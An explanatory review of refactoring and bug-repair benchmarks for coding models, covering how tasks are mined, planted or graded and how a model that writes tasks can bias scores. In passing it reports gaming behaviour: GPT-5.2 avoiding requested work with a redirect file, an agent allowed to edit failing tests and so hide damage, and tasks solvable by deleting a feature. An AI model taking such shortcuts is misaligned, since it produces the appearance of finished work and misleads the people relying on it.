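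In direct mode, GPT-5.2's answers passed the tests on 87% of the open tasks but followed only 10.6% of the rules. Its code usually worked but did not include the developers' refactoring. On the Mockito task, the developers had split one package into five and renamed several classes, while GPT-5.2 corrected spelling mistakes in class names.

Planning raised GPT-5.2's score from 7.9% ± 4.0 to 15.1% ± 5.6, but these 95% confidence intervals are wide. It halved MiniMax M2.7's score, so planning does not help every model.

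In a check that offered the oracle the plan from plan mode alongside the five others, it chose the better plan in only 71% of the cases where the designers could compare results. A better judge might therefore have raised the oracle scores, but those scores would still not show what a model can do alone, because the judge knows what the developers did.

The leaderboard for *CodeTaste* lists only these five models, the newest of which dates from March 2026.

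### Is it an error to disagree with the developers?

A low score on the open version means a model rarely made the same change as the developers. The changes it made instead may have been worse, equally good or better, and the rules cannot distinguish between these cases.

In some tasks, the hint is too vague to identify the developers' change. For example, the hint for Bytebase is "Refactor routing system". The developers had standardised the names of page routes in the browser code. Sonnet 4.5 reorganised routing on the server, GPT-5.2 removed an outdated routing method from the browser code, and both scored 0%.

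The AWS CLI task shows a smaller disagreement. The developers imported the new testing library through their own shared file, while Sonnet 4.5 imported it directly in each test file. *CodeTaste* calls the penalty for this "a bit harsh". The task also had a separate problem, in that GPT-5.2 avoided most of the requested work by adding a file that redirected the old imports to the new library and leaving all 178 test files unchanged.

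Most of the shortfall comes from models choosing a different refactoring than the developers did, rather than from names the models could not guess. Following a reductive rule means removing old code, which does not require guessing what the developers called the new code, so models would do much better on these rules if names were the main problem. In direct mode, however, GPT-5.2 followed 10.3% of the reductive rules and 9.7% of the additive ones. In oracle mode, where its plans were closer to the developers' change, it followed 26.7% and 17.8%, so names seem to matter more once a model has chosen a similar refactoring.

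The designers acknowledge that they do not know what a realistic human score would be, but they still conclude from their case studies that models have major problems choosing refactorings. The workarounds and broken builds support this conclusion, but the Bytebase result does not, because a competent developer given the same three-word hint might also have worked on a different part of the routing system.

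Developers can disagree even about changes that have already been approved. In METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), maintainers of three software projects reviewed 47 human-written pull requests that had already been merged, and accepted only 68%. Two developers who each have to choose what to refactor will probably agree less often than developers judging a given change.

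The open scores are best read as a measure of how closely the model agrees with one group of developers. The designers would need scores from experienced programmers who received the same hints before they could use the open scores to measure ability. The instructed scores are easier to interpret because the model has been told what to do.

### Giving experts a larger role

Two other refactoring benchmarks from 2026 also start from changes that developers made, but rely more on paid or volunteer experts to turn them into tasks.

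The refactoring part of SWE Atlas, from the data company Scale AI, has 70 tasks based on merged pull requests. According to *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026), professional software engineers select a change, write the description, add tests and write a rubric, a list of yes-or-no criteria. Claude Opus 4.5 then reads each answer's diff and decides whether it meets each criterion. Language models also monitor the quality of the experts' work during construction, according to the paper.

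One task concerns k6, a program that tests how websites perform under heavy traffic. The model must move the code that collects and sends data about web requests into its own package. The description lists eight types and functions that the new package must contain, so the model does not have to guess their names. About 64% of the tasks include such a list. The rubric also requires the model to delete the old versions of the code. Tests of behaviour would not detect whether it had done so.

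Besides refactoring, the k6 task requires the model to increase a connection timeout to 10 seconds. The description includes this change, so it creates no specification gap, but the task's score measures slightly more than refactoring.

Three experts independently reviewed every task, and the designers dropped any criterion that at least two of the experts considered invalid, ambiguous or too prescriptive. This is more thorough than one expert's review of 30 rules. Raghavendra and colleagues also compared Opus 4.5 with human graders on 200 judgements from all three parts of SWE Atlas. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.88. The table above implies a kappa of 0.6 for Gemini and the expert.

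Small grading errors still matter because an answer must meet every mandatory criterion. The average rubric has about 17 criteria. If all 17 were mandatory and the judge had a 1% chance of wrongly rejecting each one, a perfect answer would fail about one time in six.

The rubrics make the benchmark much harder. Every model would score between 60% and 80% on the tests alone, but the best result on Scale AI's leaderboard is 54.8%, by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Models often write the new code correctly but leave the old code in place or fail to update everything that used it.

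*SWE-Bench ProMax* (Shi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) contains 170 tasks in seven programming languages, drawn from 29,782 commits made after January 2025 whose messages contained "refactor" but not "bug fix". Human experts, with a language model's help, rewrote every description from scratch and removed tests that were too narrow or that checked unstated requirements. Whether an answer passes depends only on the remaining tests.

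| Part | CodeTaste | SWE Atlas Refactoring | SWE-Bench ProMax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solution | Project's developers | Project's developers | Project's developers |
| Selection of changes | Keywords and a model | Experts | Keywords and experts |
| Description | Model | Experts | Experts with a model's help |
| Tests | Project's developers | Project's developers and experts | Project's developers, with some tests removed by experts |
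| Other checks | Rules written by a model | Rubrics written by experts and applied by a model | None |

Shi and colleagues required each commit to edit test files, which tends to exclude purely internal refactorings because they often leave the tests unchanged. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they used to classify the finished tasks, found that 65.3% changed an interface, 43.5% added a feature and 41.2% fixed a bug. One task adds hourly scheduling to PlantUML, a diagram program that previously could schedule only in whole days.

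Shi and colleagues consider this mixture realistic because developers often fix bugs they find while restructuring code. It also means that a model may fail a task because it got a new feature or a bug fix wrong, even if it handled the restructuring well.

GPT-5.2 has the highest score on SWE-Bench ProMax, at 41.2%, compared with 69.6% on the instructed version of CodeTaste. The CodeTaste tasks involve about eight times as many files, so the size of the changes cannot explain the difference. One explanation is that CodeTaste gives partial credit for following some of the rules, while SWE-Bench ProMax gives none unless every test passes. Scores also depend on the software that lets the model edit files and run commands. With a simpler version, GPT-5.2 solved only 21.8% of the same 170 SWE-Bench ProMax tasks.

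## Having language models propose or plant the tasks

Benchmark designers can mine only refactorings that developers have already made. To avoid this limit, they can have a language model suggest a change that nobody has made yet, or have it damage good code and ask other models to repair it. People still write the solutions, either for the benchmark or as part of the original project. The model mainly influences which problems the benchmark contains and how they are described.

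### RefactorBench: a model proposes and programmers solve

For RefactorBench (March 2025), Gautam and colleagues gave GPT-4o complete project files and example refactorings from Fowler's textbook, and asked for suggestions with line numbers. To check that GPT-4o could make each core edit, they gave it the file, a design principle and a summary of the change.

If a model can make every edit separately but fails the whole task, it has probably missed a file or lost track of its earlier edits, which are the failures Gautam and colleagues wanted to measure. But checking that GPT-4o can make each edit separately also limits how long the benchmark stays useful, because no single edit is harder than GPT-4o could manage.

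Xu and colleagues write that RefactorBench "synthesizes refactoring examples using LLMs", while SWE-Refactor is free of such models' hallucinations and bias. This is wrong about RefactorBench's solutions, which experienced programmers wrote. They also wrote the tests, which *CodeTaste* likewise describes as hand-written. Elsewhere, Xu and colleagues say more accurately that language models identified the refactoring opportunities and that people, who may not have known the projects well, wrote the solutions.

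Hallucination is a small risk because a programmer had to carry out every suggestion. The set of tasks may still be biased, since it depended on what GPT-4o noticed and could do.

The hand-written tests have problems of their own. One task concerns Scrapy, a program that collects data from websites. The model must gather the parameters of the function `gunzip` into a new class called `GunzipParams` and update every call. Nine tests inspect the syntax trees of the edited files. Here are two ways to write one of the calls:

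```python
# Version 1
gunzip(GunzipParams(body, max_size))

# Version 2
params = GunzipParams(body, max_size)
gunzip(params)
```

Both versions follow the instruction, but only version 2 passes. The test accepts only a plain variable as the argument, but in version 1 the argument is a call. The test would also accept `gunzip(body)`, which doesn't use the new class. Another test checks for assignments to `self.data` and `self.max_size`, so it rejects a dataclass, a common Python shorthand for defining a class like this one. These specification gaps arose even though people wrote the tests specifically for this task. One example cannot show how common such gaps are.

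The tests also never run the code. An answer that has the right structure but breaks `gunzip` would pass.

The instructions also affect the scores. GPT-4 Turbo wrote both a vague and a detailed version. It saw the tests while writing the detailed versions, which also name the files to edit. The vague versions use the same tests, so if one leaves out a name the tests require, such as `GunzipParams`, a model can pass only by guessing it.

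GPT-4, running as an agent, solved 12% of the tasks with vague instructions and 27% with detailed ones. For the base instructions, which programmers wrote, Gautam and colleagues report 18% in their text but 22% in their abstract and results table. This difference of four tasks out of 100 is smaller than the sampling error of about 8 percentage points. A later run with GPT-4o gave 21%. A human developer with a code editor and five minutes per task solved 87%.

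These model scores are now far out of date. In *RefactorPlatform* (Ben Amor, Mali and colleagues, 2026), the inexpensive model Qwen3.6-flash solved 59% of the tasks with base instructions and 71% with detailed ones. A tool for searching the project's code raised these figures to 74% and 86%. With the same tool and detailed instructions, DeepSeek-V4-Pro reached 89%. The researchers left out the strongest models because of the cost, but RefactorBench probably has little room left to distinguish between them.

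### SmellBench: an agent makes good code worse

Programmers use the term "code smell" for a sign of poor design in code that may work perfectly well. Lin, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SmellBench*, had an AI agent plant smells in seven popular Python projects. The original code serves as the reference solution. (Another benchmark from 2026 has the same name.)

One argument for planting tasks is that commit histories are a poor source of refactorings. Developers often spread a refactoring over several commits and mix it with new features and bug fixes, so usable examples are sparse and unevenly distributed. SWE-Refactor's yield of about one task per 136 commits supports this. An agent, by contrast, can plant whichever flaw the designers want, as often as they want, without other changes around it.

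The benchmark covers seven flaws:

- feature envy, where a method relies mostly on another class's data;
- god classes, which have too many responsibilities;
- data clumps, groups of variables that always appear together;
- shotgun surgery, where one change requires edits in many places;
- dead code, which the program never uses;
- interfaces so broad that other code depends on methods it doesn't need;
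- deep inlining, where a chain of separate methods has become one long one, roughly the receipt example in reverse.

Construction takes three steps once the projects are ready:

1. **Discovery.** A script keeps source files with more than 500 lines. For each smell, the agent finds five places where it would be easy to plant, with at most two in the same file. Without such limits, agents tend to choose places in the files they open first.
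2. **Injection.** The agent adds the smell at one of three levels of difficulty. It also writes two instructions, one that names the smell and the file, and one that adds the class or method.
3. **Validation.** A program runs up to ten relevant tests for each affected method. If any fail, the agent receives the error messages and tries to repair the code without removing the smell. The pipeline drops the case if the tests fail again or if no relevant tests exist.

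In one example from Click, a library for command-line programs, the agent changed the parser to keep its internal state after parsing. Another class could then read this state, which created feature envy. A good answer would make the state private again and move the logic back to the parser.

The validation has two weaknesses. Ten tests per method may miss a change in behaviour. The repair prompt also allows the agent to "adjust test-related code if needed", so it could edit a failing test and hide the damage it has done.

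The benchmark has 294 tasks, one for each combination of seven smells, seven projects, three levels and two kinds of instruction. In a published example, both instructions refer to the same planted flaw. If every pair of instructions shares a flaw in this way, the benchmark contains only 147 different flaws.

### Grading a planted design flaw

Tests cannot show whether a model has removed a smell, because the code passes them with the smell in place. Lin and colleagues report the test results and whether the model found the right class or method, but the main scores come from a language model acting as judge. It grades four qualities:

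- code quality, meaning how readable and maintainable the code is;
- structural soundness, meaning how sensibly it divides responsibilities;
- cross-file coordination, meaning whether related files are consistent;
- smell elimination, meaning how completely the planted flaw is gone.

Before grading, a model analyses the change that introduced the code smell, and the judge receives this analysis along with the answer's diff. The label therefore depends heavily on how one model interprets the damage another model did, even though people wrote the original code.

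Claude Sonnet 4.5, running in the Qwen Code agent, had the best smell-elimination score, 50.34 out of 100. The score is an average grade, not the share of tasks solved. On the judge's scale, a grade of 4 or 5 out of 10 means that the model fixed only the most obvious location. The original code scored 96.6. Lin and colleagues attribute the missing points to the judge's tendency to withhold full marks, but acknowledge that some of the original code may also have had flaws.

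The same combination passed the tests on 93.9% of tasks, so most answers worked but left part of the flaw behind. Shotgun surgery was especially hard. Its tasks involve 5.7 files on average, but Claude Sonnet 4.5, this time in the OpenHands agent, edited only 2.7. Some failures may reflect slowness more than a lack of skill, since each attempt was limited to 20 minutes and timeouts made up 77% of DeepSeek-V3.2's failures.

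Planting flaws also lets benchmark designers set the difficulty, but the result can be artificial. In hard feature-envy tasks, the agent planting the flaw must make it look intentional, spread it over at least four files and include a red herring. Developers seldom make code confusing on purpose, although real code can be just as confusing.

Lin and colleagues admit that the planted flaws resemble one another, which may encourage models to reuse the same kind of solution. According to their appendix, Claude Opus 4.6 planted all of them. The 294 tasks are therefore less varied than they would be if different developers had written the flaws, and a model that learns to recognise how Opus 4.6 plants flaws could improve its score without getting better at refactoring.

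### SWE-smith: breaking code on purpose

Bugs are easier to grade than code smells because a test can detect them. For SWE-smith, Yang and colleagues got each project and its tests running before creating any tasks. SWE-bench creates tasks first and may need a separate installation for each one. Setting up SWE-smith's 128 projects and creating its 50,000 tasks cost $1,360 and took about 20 hours of one researcher's time.

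The cheapest method creates the bug with a program instead of a language model. The program chooses from 13 kinds of edit to a syntax tree, such as swapping the two branches of a condition, deleting a loop or changing an operator. In the receipt example, it might turn `item.price * item.quantity` into `item.price + item.quantity`. For two pens at 3 euros each, the total becomes 5 instead of 6, so the test fails and the pipeline keeps the bug. If the pens cost 2 euros each, both formulas give 4, so no test fails and the pipeline discards the bug.

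In every method, this filter ensures that a test can detect the bug, but it also removes bugs that the project's tests miss, which may be the ones that survive longest in real software.

In another method, OpenAI's o3-mini receives a working function and plants a bug in it. The prompt includes three randomly chosen suggestions, such as shifting a loop boundary by one or mishandling an empty list. The model is also told not to add comments about the bug, because it otherwise tended to mark the bug's location. This method succeeds more often than asking a model to write the function from scratch, where any bugs are unintended. The pipeline can also combine several bugs from the same file or directory into a larger task.

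| Method | Attempts that broke a test | Tasks | Median lines changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based edits | 40.2% | 15,641 | 5 |
| Model plants a bug | 56.0% | 17,887 | 3 |
| Model rewrites a function | 35.0% | 4,173 | 24 |
| Model undoes a pull request | 33.8% | 2,344 | 14 |
| Combined bugs | 96.9% | 10,092 | 11 |

A language model then writes the description from the change, one of the failing tests and the test output. The description includes code that reproduces the bug. This reduces the risk of a specification gap, but it also gives the solver an example taken from the hidden tests, which someone reporting a real bug could not provide.

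### BugPilot: breaking code by accident

In *BugPilot*, Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025) object that deliberate bugs are mostly small and local, while many real ones appear when developers add something new. They therefore asked an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4 to invent a feature for each of SWE-smith's projects and add it without breaking anything. If an existing test failed afterwards, they kept the result as a bug. For comparison, they asked the same agent to plant bugs deliberately.

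| Part | SmellBench | SWE-smith (rule-based edits) | BugPilot (added features) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of change | Model, from seven types of flaw | Program, at random | Nobody chose the bug; the model chose the feature |
| Starting code | Project's developers, except for the flaw | Project's developers, except for the edit | Project's developers, plus a feature by the model |
| Description | Model | Model | Model |
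| Solution | Project's developers: the original code | Project's developers: the original code | Project's developers: the code without the feature |
| Tests or checks | Project's developers and a model as judge | Project's developers | Project's developers |
| Filter | Program: tests must pass | Program: a test must fail | Program: a test must fail |

SWE-smith's rule-based tasks are neither commit-mined nor model-written as defined here, because the model writes only the description.

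Sonwane and colleagues had a language model summarise bugs from several collections and derive ten categories, then had a model assign each bug to one. SWE-smith's bugs were mostly errors in logic and conditions. The agent's deliberate bugs mostly involved outdated stored information or data that different parts of a program share by mistake. Its accidental bugs were spread more evenly across the categories, much like those in SWE-bench and in R2E-Gym, a collection based on real commits.

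This is some evidence that accidental bugs are more varied than deliberate ones. However, the prompt for deliberate bugs suggested shared data, global variables and unexpected changes to stored values, so the agent largely produced bugs of those kinds. A prompt with a wider range of suggestions might have produced more varied bugs.

The categories assigned to the examples are also doubtful. One published example comes from Pygments, a program that colours code to make it easier to read. The agent had improved the contrast of some colours, and a test failed with a message that began with congratulations and contained a request to update the stored values. Yet the example is categorised as a mistake in copying or sharing data.

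In this case and at least one other, the supposed bug is only an outdated test. Faker, a library that generates fake names and addresses, has a test that compares its categories of data with a fixed list, so the test failed when the agent added a category for technology. A developer who wanted the new category would update the list. But the task description presents the extra category as the problem, and a model can solve the task by deleting it.

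A solver can take the same shortcut in every task of this kind by removing the whole feature, because the project passed its tests before the agent added it. In a real project, removing the feature would often be the wrong repair.

The accidental bugs resemble real ones only in their categories. The patches that create them are much larger, averaging 4,376 tokens, compared with 394 for patches in SWE-bench Verified and 598 in SWE-smith. Roughly half of the lines they add are documentation.

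Accidental bugs were harder than deliberate ones for two of the three models tested. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 41.4% of the accidental bugs and 54.6% of the deliberate ones, and GPT-5 solved 53.4% and 67.8%. GPT-4o did better on the accidental bugs, solving 18.5% of them and 13.4% of the deliberate ones, although Sonwane and colleagues describe the accidental bugs as the hardest for all three models.

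### Training on planted bugs and testing with them

SWE-smith and BugPilot exist mainly to train models. Usually, a strong model attempts the tasks and a weaker model learns from the successful attempts. Unsolvable tasks do little harm in training because they produce no successful attempts, but in a benchmark they count as failures and lower every model's score.

A benchmark needs hard tasks because it cannot distinguish between two models that solve everything. However, harder tasks did not clearly make better training material when Yang and colleagues trained models on four sets of SWE-smith tasks. From the easiest set to the hardest, the models scored 12.4%, 10.8%, 13.6% and 12.2% on SWE-bench Verified.

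The training results are weak evidence about which bugs would make a good test. Yang and colleagues found that training on bugs o3-mini planted deliberately gave the lowest score, 5.7%, compared with 8.6% for rule-based edits, 8.8% for rewritten functions and 9.2% for undone pull requests. The last three scores are too close to rank.

Sonwane and colleagues found a similar weakness in deliberate bugs. Adding accidental bugs to the training data of a model with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) raised its score from 49.9% to 51.9%, while adding deliberate ones had no effect. But with a 14-billion-parameter model and the same training method, accidental bugs lowered the score from 41.1% to 40.4%, so their advantage is at best small.

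Other researchers have used planted bugs for measurement. *Breakpoint* (2025) describes more than 900 repair tasks made by corrupting functions in real projects. Its designers make tasks harder by choosing functions that are more complicated internally or that matter more to the rest of the program, or by corrupting several connected functions at once. The best models solved 55% of the easiest tasks and none of the hardest. Controlling the difficulty in these ways lets researchers investigate whether a model struggles with complicated code or with connections between distant parts of a program. Commit mining doesn't allow this control, because designers have to take the changes that developers happened to make.

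*Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) describes a repair test that uses models' mistakes in rewriting methods from Django. Qwen3-32B supplied 89 failed attempts. For the methods it wrote correctly, the smaller Qwen3-8B supplied 83 more, and then Qwen3-0.6B supplied 126. All three models succeeded on the remaining 61 methods, so a program shuffled parts of the code instead.

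The solver receives the broken file and the error output, and must return a corrected method that passes Django's tests, which provide a clear check. In 298 of the 359 tasks (83%), the mistake is one that a model really made. But all 298 mistakes come from Qwen models, so the benchmark mostly measures how well other models can repair Qwen's mistakes.

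## How a model that writes tasks can skew the scores

A benchmark built from Qwen's mistakes may be easier or harder for a Qwen model than for its competitors, and the same concern applies to any benchmark that a language model helped write. Tasks that are too easy for every model by the same amount do little harm, because all the scores rise and the ranking stays the same. Self-bias, in which a benchmark favors the model that helped write it, is worse because it raises that model's score relative to the others.

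A model can favour itself in four ways when it makes a benchmark:

- It avoids tasks it cannot do. A model that has to supply a solution with each task will tend to choose tasks it can solve.
- It writes in patterns it handles well. If it names variables and phrases instructions in its usual way, it may understand them better than other models do.
- It produces a narrow range of tasks. If it nearly always plants bugs in loop boundaries, a model that happens to be good at loop boundaries will do well, and that may be the author itself.
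- It prefers its own answers when grading. This can happen only if a model judges the answers, as in SmellBench, and not if tests alone decide.

### Measuring self-bias in translation

The clearest measurements come from translation. Xu and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich (not the designers of SWE-Refactor) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 to write texts in Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo. All three models translated every text into English. Each model then graded all three translations of the texts it had written, which produced three benchmarks, each written and graded by one model.

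The researchers converted the grades into ranks, where 1 is best, and defined self-bias as:

self-bias = model's rank on its own benchmark − its mean rank on the other models' benchmarks

A negative value means that the model ranks itself better than its peers rank it. These are the average ranks across the four languages:

| Translator | Gemini's benchmark | GPT-4.1's benchmark | Claude's benchmark |
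|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.222 | 1.509 | 1.457 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.525 | 1.222 | 1.506 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.564 | 1.782 | 1.123 |

For Claude, the formula gives 1.123 − (1.564 + 1.782) ÷ 2 = −0.550. The values for Gemini and GPT-4.1 are −0.261 and −0.294. (Without ties, the ranks in each column would average 2, so the translations must often have received equal grades.)

Each model came first on its own benchmark. Claude came last on the other two, so anyone choosing a translator would see Claude ranked first or last depending on which model had made the test.

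Much of this bias comes from grading. When the researchers kept the texts but replaced the grader with MetricX-QE, a separate program that estimates translation quality, Claude's self-bias shrank from −0.550 to −0.093 and Gemini's from −0.261 to −0.124. GPT-4.1's shrank much less, from −0.294 to −0.239, so the texts seem to matter more in its case. The models also favoured their own translations when they graded translations of texts that people had written.

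The evidence for avoidance is less clear. Models translated their own texts better if they had written a reference translation at the same time, which suggests that they chose texts they could translate. The effect was largest for Gemini in Bemba, where its error score fell from 8.49 to 2.73. But when Gemini wrote texts without a translation, it repeated a phrase over and over in about 22% of them, and having to supply a translation may have prevented some of this repetition. Avoidance cannot fully explain self-bias, because the bias persisted when the models wrote no reference translations.

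The repetitive texts are also an odd example of a model handling its own patterns well. When Gemini translated the repetitive Bemba texts it had written, 81% of the translations kept the repetition, compared with 87% for GPT-4.1 and 95% for Claude.

The researchers tested whether a narrow range of texts contributes to self-bias by comparing the 50 most varied and the 50 least varied of each model's 200 texts per language, using the independent grader. Self-bias was weaker on the varied texts for all three models. Claude's went from −0.205 on the least varied texts to 0.045 on the most varied, which is no self-bias, but GPT-4.1's only went from −0.296 to −0.195.

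### How far this applies to code

Self-bias was much weaker, between −0.15 and 0.14, when the models wrote in English and translated into Bemba or Aymara, two languages with little training text. Xu and colleagues argue that models produce varied text in languages they handle well, but repeat a few patterns of their own in languages they handle badly.

Models have seen huge amounts of Python and Java, so by this argument self-bias should be weak in most coding benchmarks and stronger in rare programming languages. But GPT-4.1 was an exception in a second experiment, in which the models wrote and graded questions for chatbots. Its self-bias was −0.205 in English, nearly the same as its −0.218 in Bemba, while Gemini and Claude showed almost no self-bias in English.

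Coding benchmarks also differ from the translation experiment in how they grade solutions. SWE-smith and BugPilot use tests, which don't favor any model's style. SmellBench uses a model as judge, and Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the judge's preferences may influence the results.

Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, show how to check such a judge. They had eight models write Java and Python functions, then judge the correctness of their own functions, each other's and some written by people. They also ran tests on all the functions to see which judgments were right, so they could tell whether a model that rated its own code higher was biased or had written better code. All eight models are now old, and even the best judge, GPT-4-turbo, accepted half of the incorrect functions.

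The effect of avoidance may even be reversed when a model creates bugs by rewriting functions from scratch, because the tasks then consist of functions that model has just got wrong. Pham, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Synth*, had Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B rewrite functions and classes this way, then asked the same model to repair them. Although it could see the output of the failed tests, it left 87% of the faulty functions and 94% of the faulty classes unrepaired. Such a benchmark could easily put the model that wrote it at a disadvantage, but confirming this would require testing other models on the same bugs.

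### Wrong answers in the key

A model that writes the answer key can also inflate its own score by putting its mistakes into the key and then repeating them when it takes the test. *SILENCER* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that this was the largest source of self-bias in mathematics and language-understanding questions.

They measured self-bias against a benchmark written by people instead of against other models' benchmarks. First they divided a model's accuracy by the average accuracy of a group of reference models, to allow for differences in difficulty:

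relative score = model's accuracy ÷ average accuracy of the reference models

self-bias = relative score on the model's own benchmark − relative score on the human-written benchmark

Suppose a model gets 66% on its own questions, where the average is 60%, and 50% on the human-written questions, where the average is also 50%. Its relative scores are 1.1 and 1.0, so its self-bias is 0.1. Here, unlike in the translation study, a positive value means the model does better on its own benchmark.

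Across seven models, the average was 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. To separate the causes, the researchers changed one part of the benchmark at a time:

| Part supplied by the model | Mathematics | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the questions | 0.021 | 0.006 |
| Choice of questions | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Answer key | 0.092 | 0.055 |

The figures for the choice of questions depend on OpenAI's o3-mini, which reworded and answered the questions when people should have done so. The three effects add up to more than the total, so they must overlap.

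A model can score higher because it wrote the answer key. Suppose model A answers a hard question with 7 in 80% of attempts and 9 in the rest, while model B does the opposite. If A writes the key, A's later answer matches it with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 68%, while B's answer matches it with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32%. These probabilities don't depend on the correct answer, so A has the same advantage even if the correct answer is 12.

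This problem is smaller in benchmarks such as SWE-smith, where developers wrote the solutions and tests. It could affect benchmarks in which a model writes part of the label, such as the static-analysis rules in CodeTaste.

Some models instead did relatively worse on most, and in some cases all, of the model-written benchmarks, including their own, than on the human-written one. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to contamination. If a model saw the human-written questions in training, its relative score on them is too high, and subtracting that score makes its self-bias look too low or even negative.

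They checked this explanation with ConStat, a method for detecting contamination. It flagged two of the seven models in mathematics and four in language understanding, and these were the models with the negative results. However, ConStat predicts a model's score on the human-written benchmark from its scores on synthetic ones, and flags the model if the real score is higher. It therefore detects much the same pattern that contamination is supposed to explain. The models might instead be bad at the kinds of questions that other models write.

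The researchers reduced self-bias by combining questions from all the models into one benchmark. They also had the models rephrase each other's questions and reconsider their own answer keys after seeing the other models' answers. In mathematics, average self-bias fell from 0.121 to 0.014. Most of the reduction came from combining the questions, because each model then answered only a few of its own.

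### Do bugs from different authors give different scores?

The source of a bug matters only if it affects how hard the bug is for some models. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested whether it does, using Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. Twelve models read a specification and a piece of code and decided whether the code was correct. For 42 designs, the benchmark had both a "real" bug and a mutant, a version in which a program had changed a single operator.

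That gave 504 judgements on real bugs and 504 on mutants. The models missed the real bugs 28 times (5.6%) and the mutants 9 times (1.8%). This may be because a swapped operator stands out, while a real bug sits in code that otherwise looks convincing.

The "real" bugs in this comparison are failed attempts by Qwen2.5-Coder models, so the experiment compares a model's accidental errors with a program's deliberate ones. It includes no human-written bugs on these designs. It also cannot test for self-bias, because none of the twelve reviewers was a Qwen model. The 504 judgements are weaker statistical evidence than 504 independent ones would be, since one difficult bug could fool several reviewers.

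Choi, Kaya and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair*, do include bugs by people. Their benchmark, BugSourceBench, has 127 Python tasks, each with the same description and tests but four different faulty programs:

- a correct solution into which a person put a bug;
- a failed attempt by GPT-5-mini, which a person then edited;
- a failed attempt by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B;
- a failed attempt by gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download.

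The two unedited kinds of model error were much harder to repair. A small Qwen model trained on bugs it had made itself fixed about 11% of these errors, compared with about 48% of the bugs that people had helped create.

This doesn't necessarily mean that models make subtler mistakes. The human-written bugs consist of one to four small edits to a working program, whereas a failed attempt may be wrong throughout. In addition, all three models had failed each of the 127 tasks, so some tasks may have hidden requirements that neither the first attempt nor the repair could satisfy.

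The models' ranking changed with the source of the bugs. A Claude Sonnet model repaired 81.1% of the human-written bugs and GPT-5.2 repaired 67.7%. On gpt-oss-20b's errors, GPT-5.2 repaired 50.4% and the Claude model 44.9%. That lead is only seven tasks, but the gap between the models shifted by 19 percentage points from one set to the other, which is harder to attribute to chance. GPT-5.2 may be better at repairing the errors of another OpenAI model, or it may just be better at repairing badly broken programs.

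Choi and colleagues also trained one model both to plant bugs and to repair the bugs it planted, rewarding it for planting bugs that were hard but not impossible to fix. It became better at repairing model-written bugs, but after some early progress it became worse at repairing bugs written by people. The bugs it planted had gradually become less realistic, because a test can detect that a program is broken but not whether a person would break it that way.

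### Realistic and difficult bugs can still be biased

Designers often defend synthetic bugs by showing that people cannot tell them from real ones. In SWE-Synth's human study, 11 people with Python experience looked at bugs with their fixes and error messages, and labelled each bug real or synthetic. They were right in 208 of 377 cases, or 55%, compared with about 50% for guessing. They recognised 65% of the real bugs but 45% of the synthetic ones, partly because they answered "real" 60% of the time.

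*SWE-at-Scale* reports an even better result for synthetic bugs. It reversed 13,407 bug fixes by developers and used them to train a small Qwen model to turn correct code into buggy code. In a second version, the model describes the bug in words and another model then edits the code. Three software engineers compared these bugs with real ones from SWE-bench Verified. In 61% of the comparisons, they thought they would be more likely to meet the second version's synthetic bug in practice.

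Both studies measure whether bugs look natural to people. A model could still have an advantage on natural-looking bugs if they are the kind it repairs well.

Training on real fixes made the bugs more varied. After 200 attempts per file, 88% of the usable bugs from the first version of the trained model were unique, compared with 62% from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which had no special training for planting bugs. Within a file, the trained model's bugs were about as varied as an even mix of four types, while DeepSeek's were about as varied as an even mix of just over two. DeepSeek's narrow range is the clearest sign in code of the lack of variety that contributed to self-bias in translation.

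The bugs were also difficult. Four models solved 70% to 97% of SWE-bench Verified, but only 32% to 48% of the tasks in the first version of SWE-at-Scale and 17% to 37% of those in the second.

In another project, a fairly weak model made a hard benchmark. *Diff-Based Code Corruption Using LLMs for Large-Scale Bugfix Benchmarking* (Szalontai, Verebics et al., 2026) presents MegaBugFix, a set of 12,629 faulty Python programs. The researchers generated them with WizardCoder-13B, which they had trained on pairs of accepted and rejected answers to programming exercises. The training was necessary because models without it tended to insert obvious bugs. Even GPT-4, in an earlier benchmark, sometimes added a comment that pointed out the bug.

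Thirteen models with up to 32 billion parameters scored lower on MegaBugFix than on three established benchmarks. Szalontai and colleagues take this as a sign that MegaBugFix's bugs are harder and more varied. But their comparison leaves out bugs from real projects, and the typical program in MegaBugFix has only 11 lines.

A benchmark's difficulty is weak evidence about self-bias, since a benchmark can be hard for every model and still be slightly easier for the model that wrote it. Difficulty can also come from unclear descriptions or faulty tests, which don't make the benchmark better.

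### Comparing authors with winners

A simple check is to see whether the model that helped to make a benchmark also came first:

| Benchmark | Model that helped to make it | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| CodeTaste | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 |
| RefactorBench | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet in early tests |
| BugPilot | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5 |
| SmellBench | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

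The company whose model wrote the tasks lost in three of the four cases, so self-bias evidently doesn't guarantee a win. But we can't tell from the table whether self-bias exists. On *CodeTaste*, GPT-5.2 scored more than twice as high as Sonnet 4.5, which wrote the descriptions and rules. Even if writing them had given Sonnet 4.5 an extra 10 points, GPT-5.2 would still have won easily.

Sonnet 4.5 may have done well on SmellBench because another Claude model planted the flaws, or because Sonnet 4.5 was the best of the six models at refactoring. Telling these explanations apart would require testing it on similar flaws planted by a different author.

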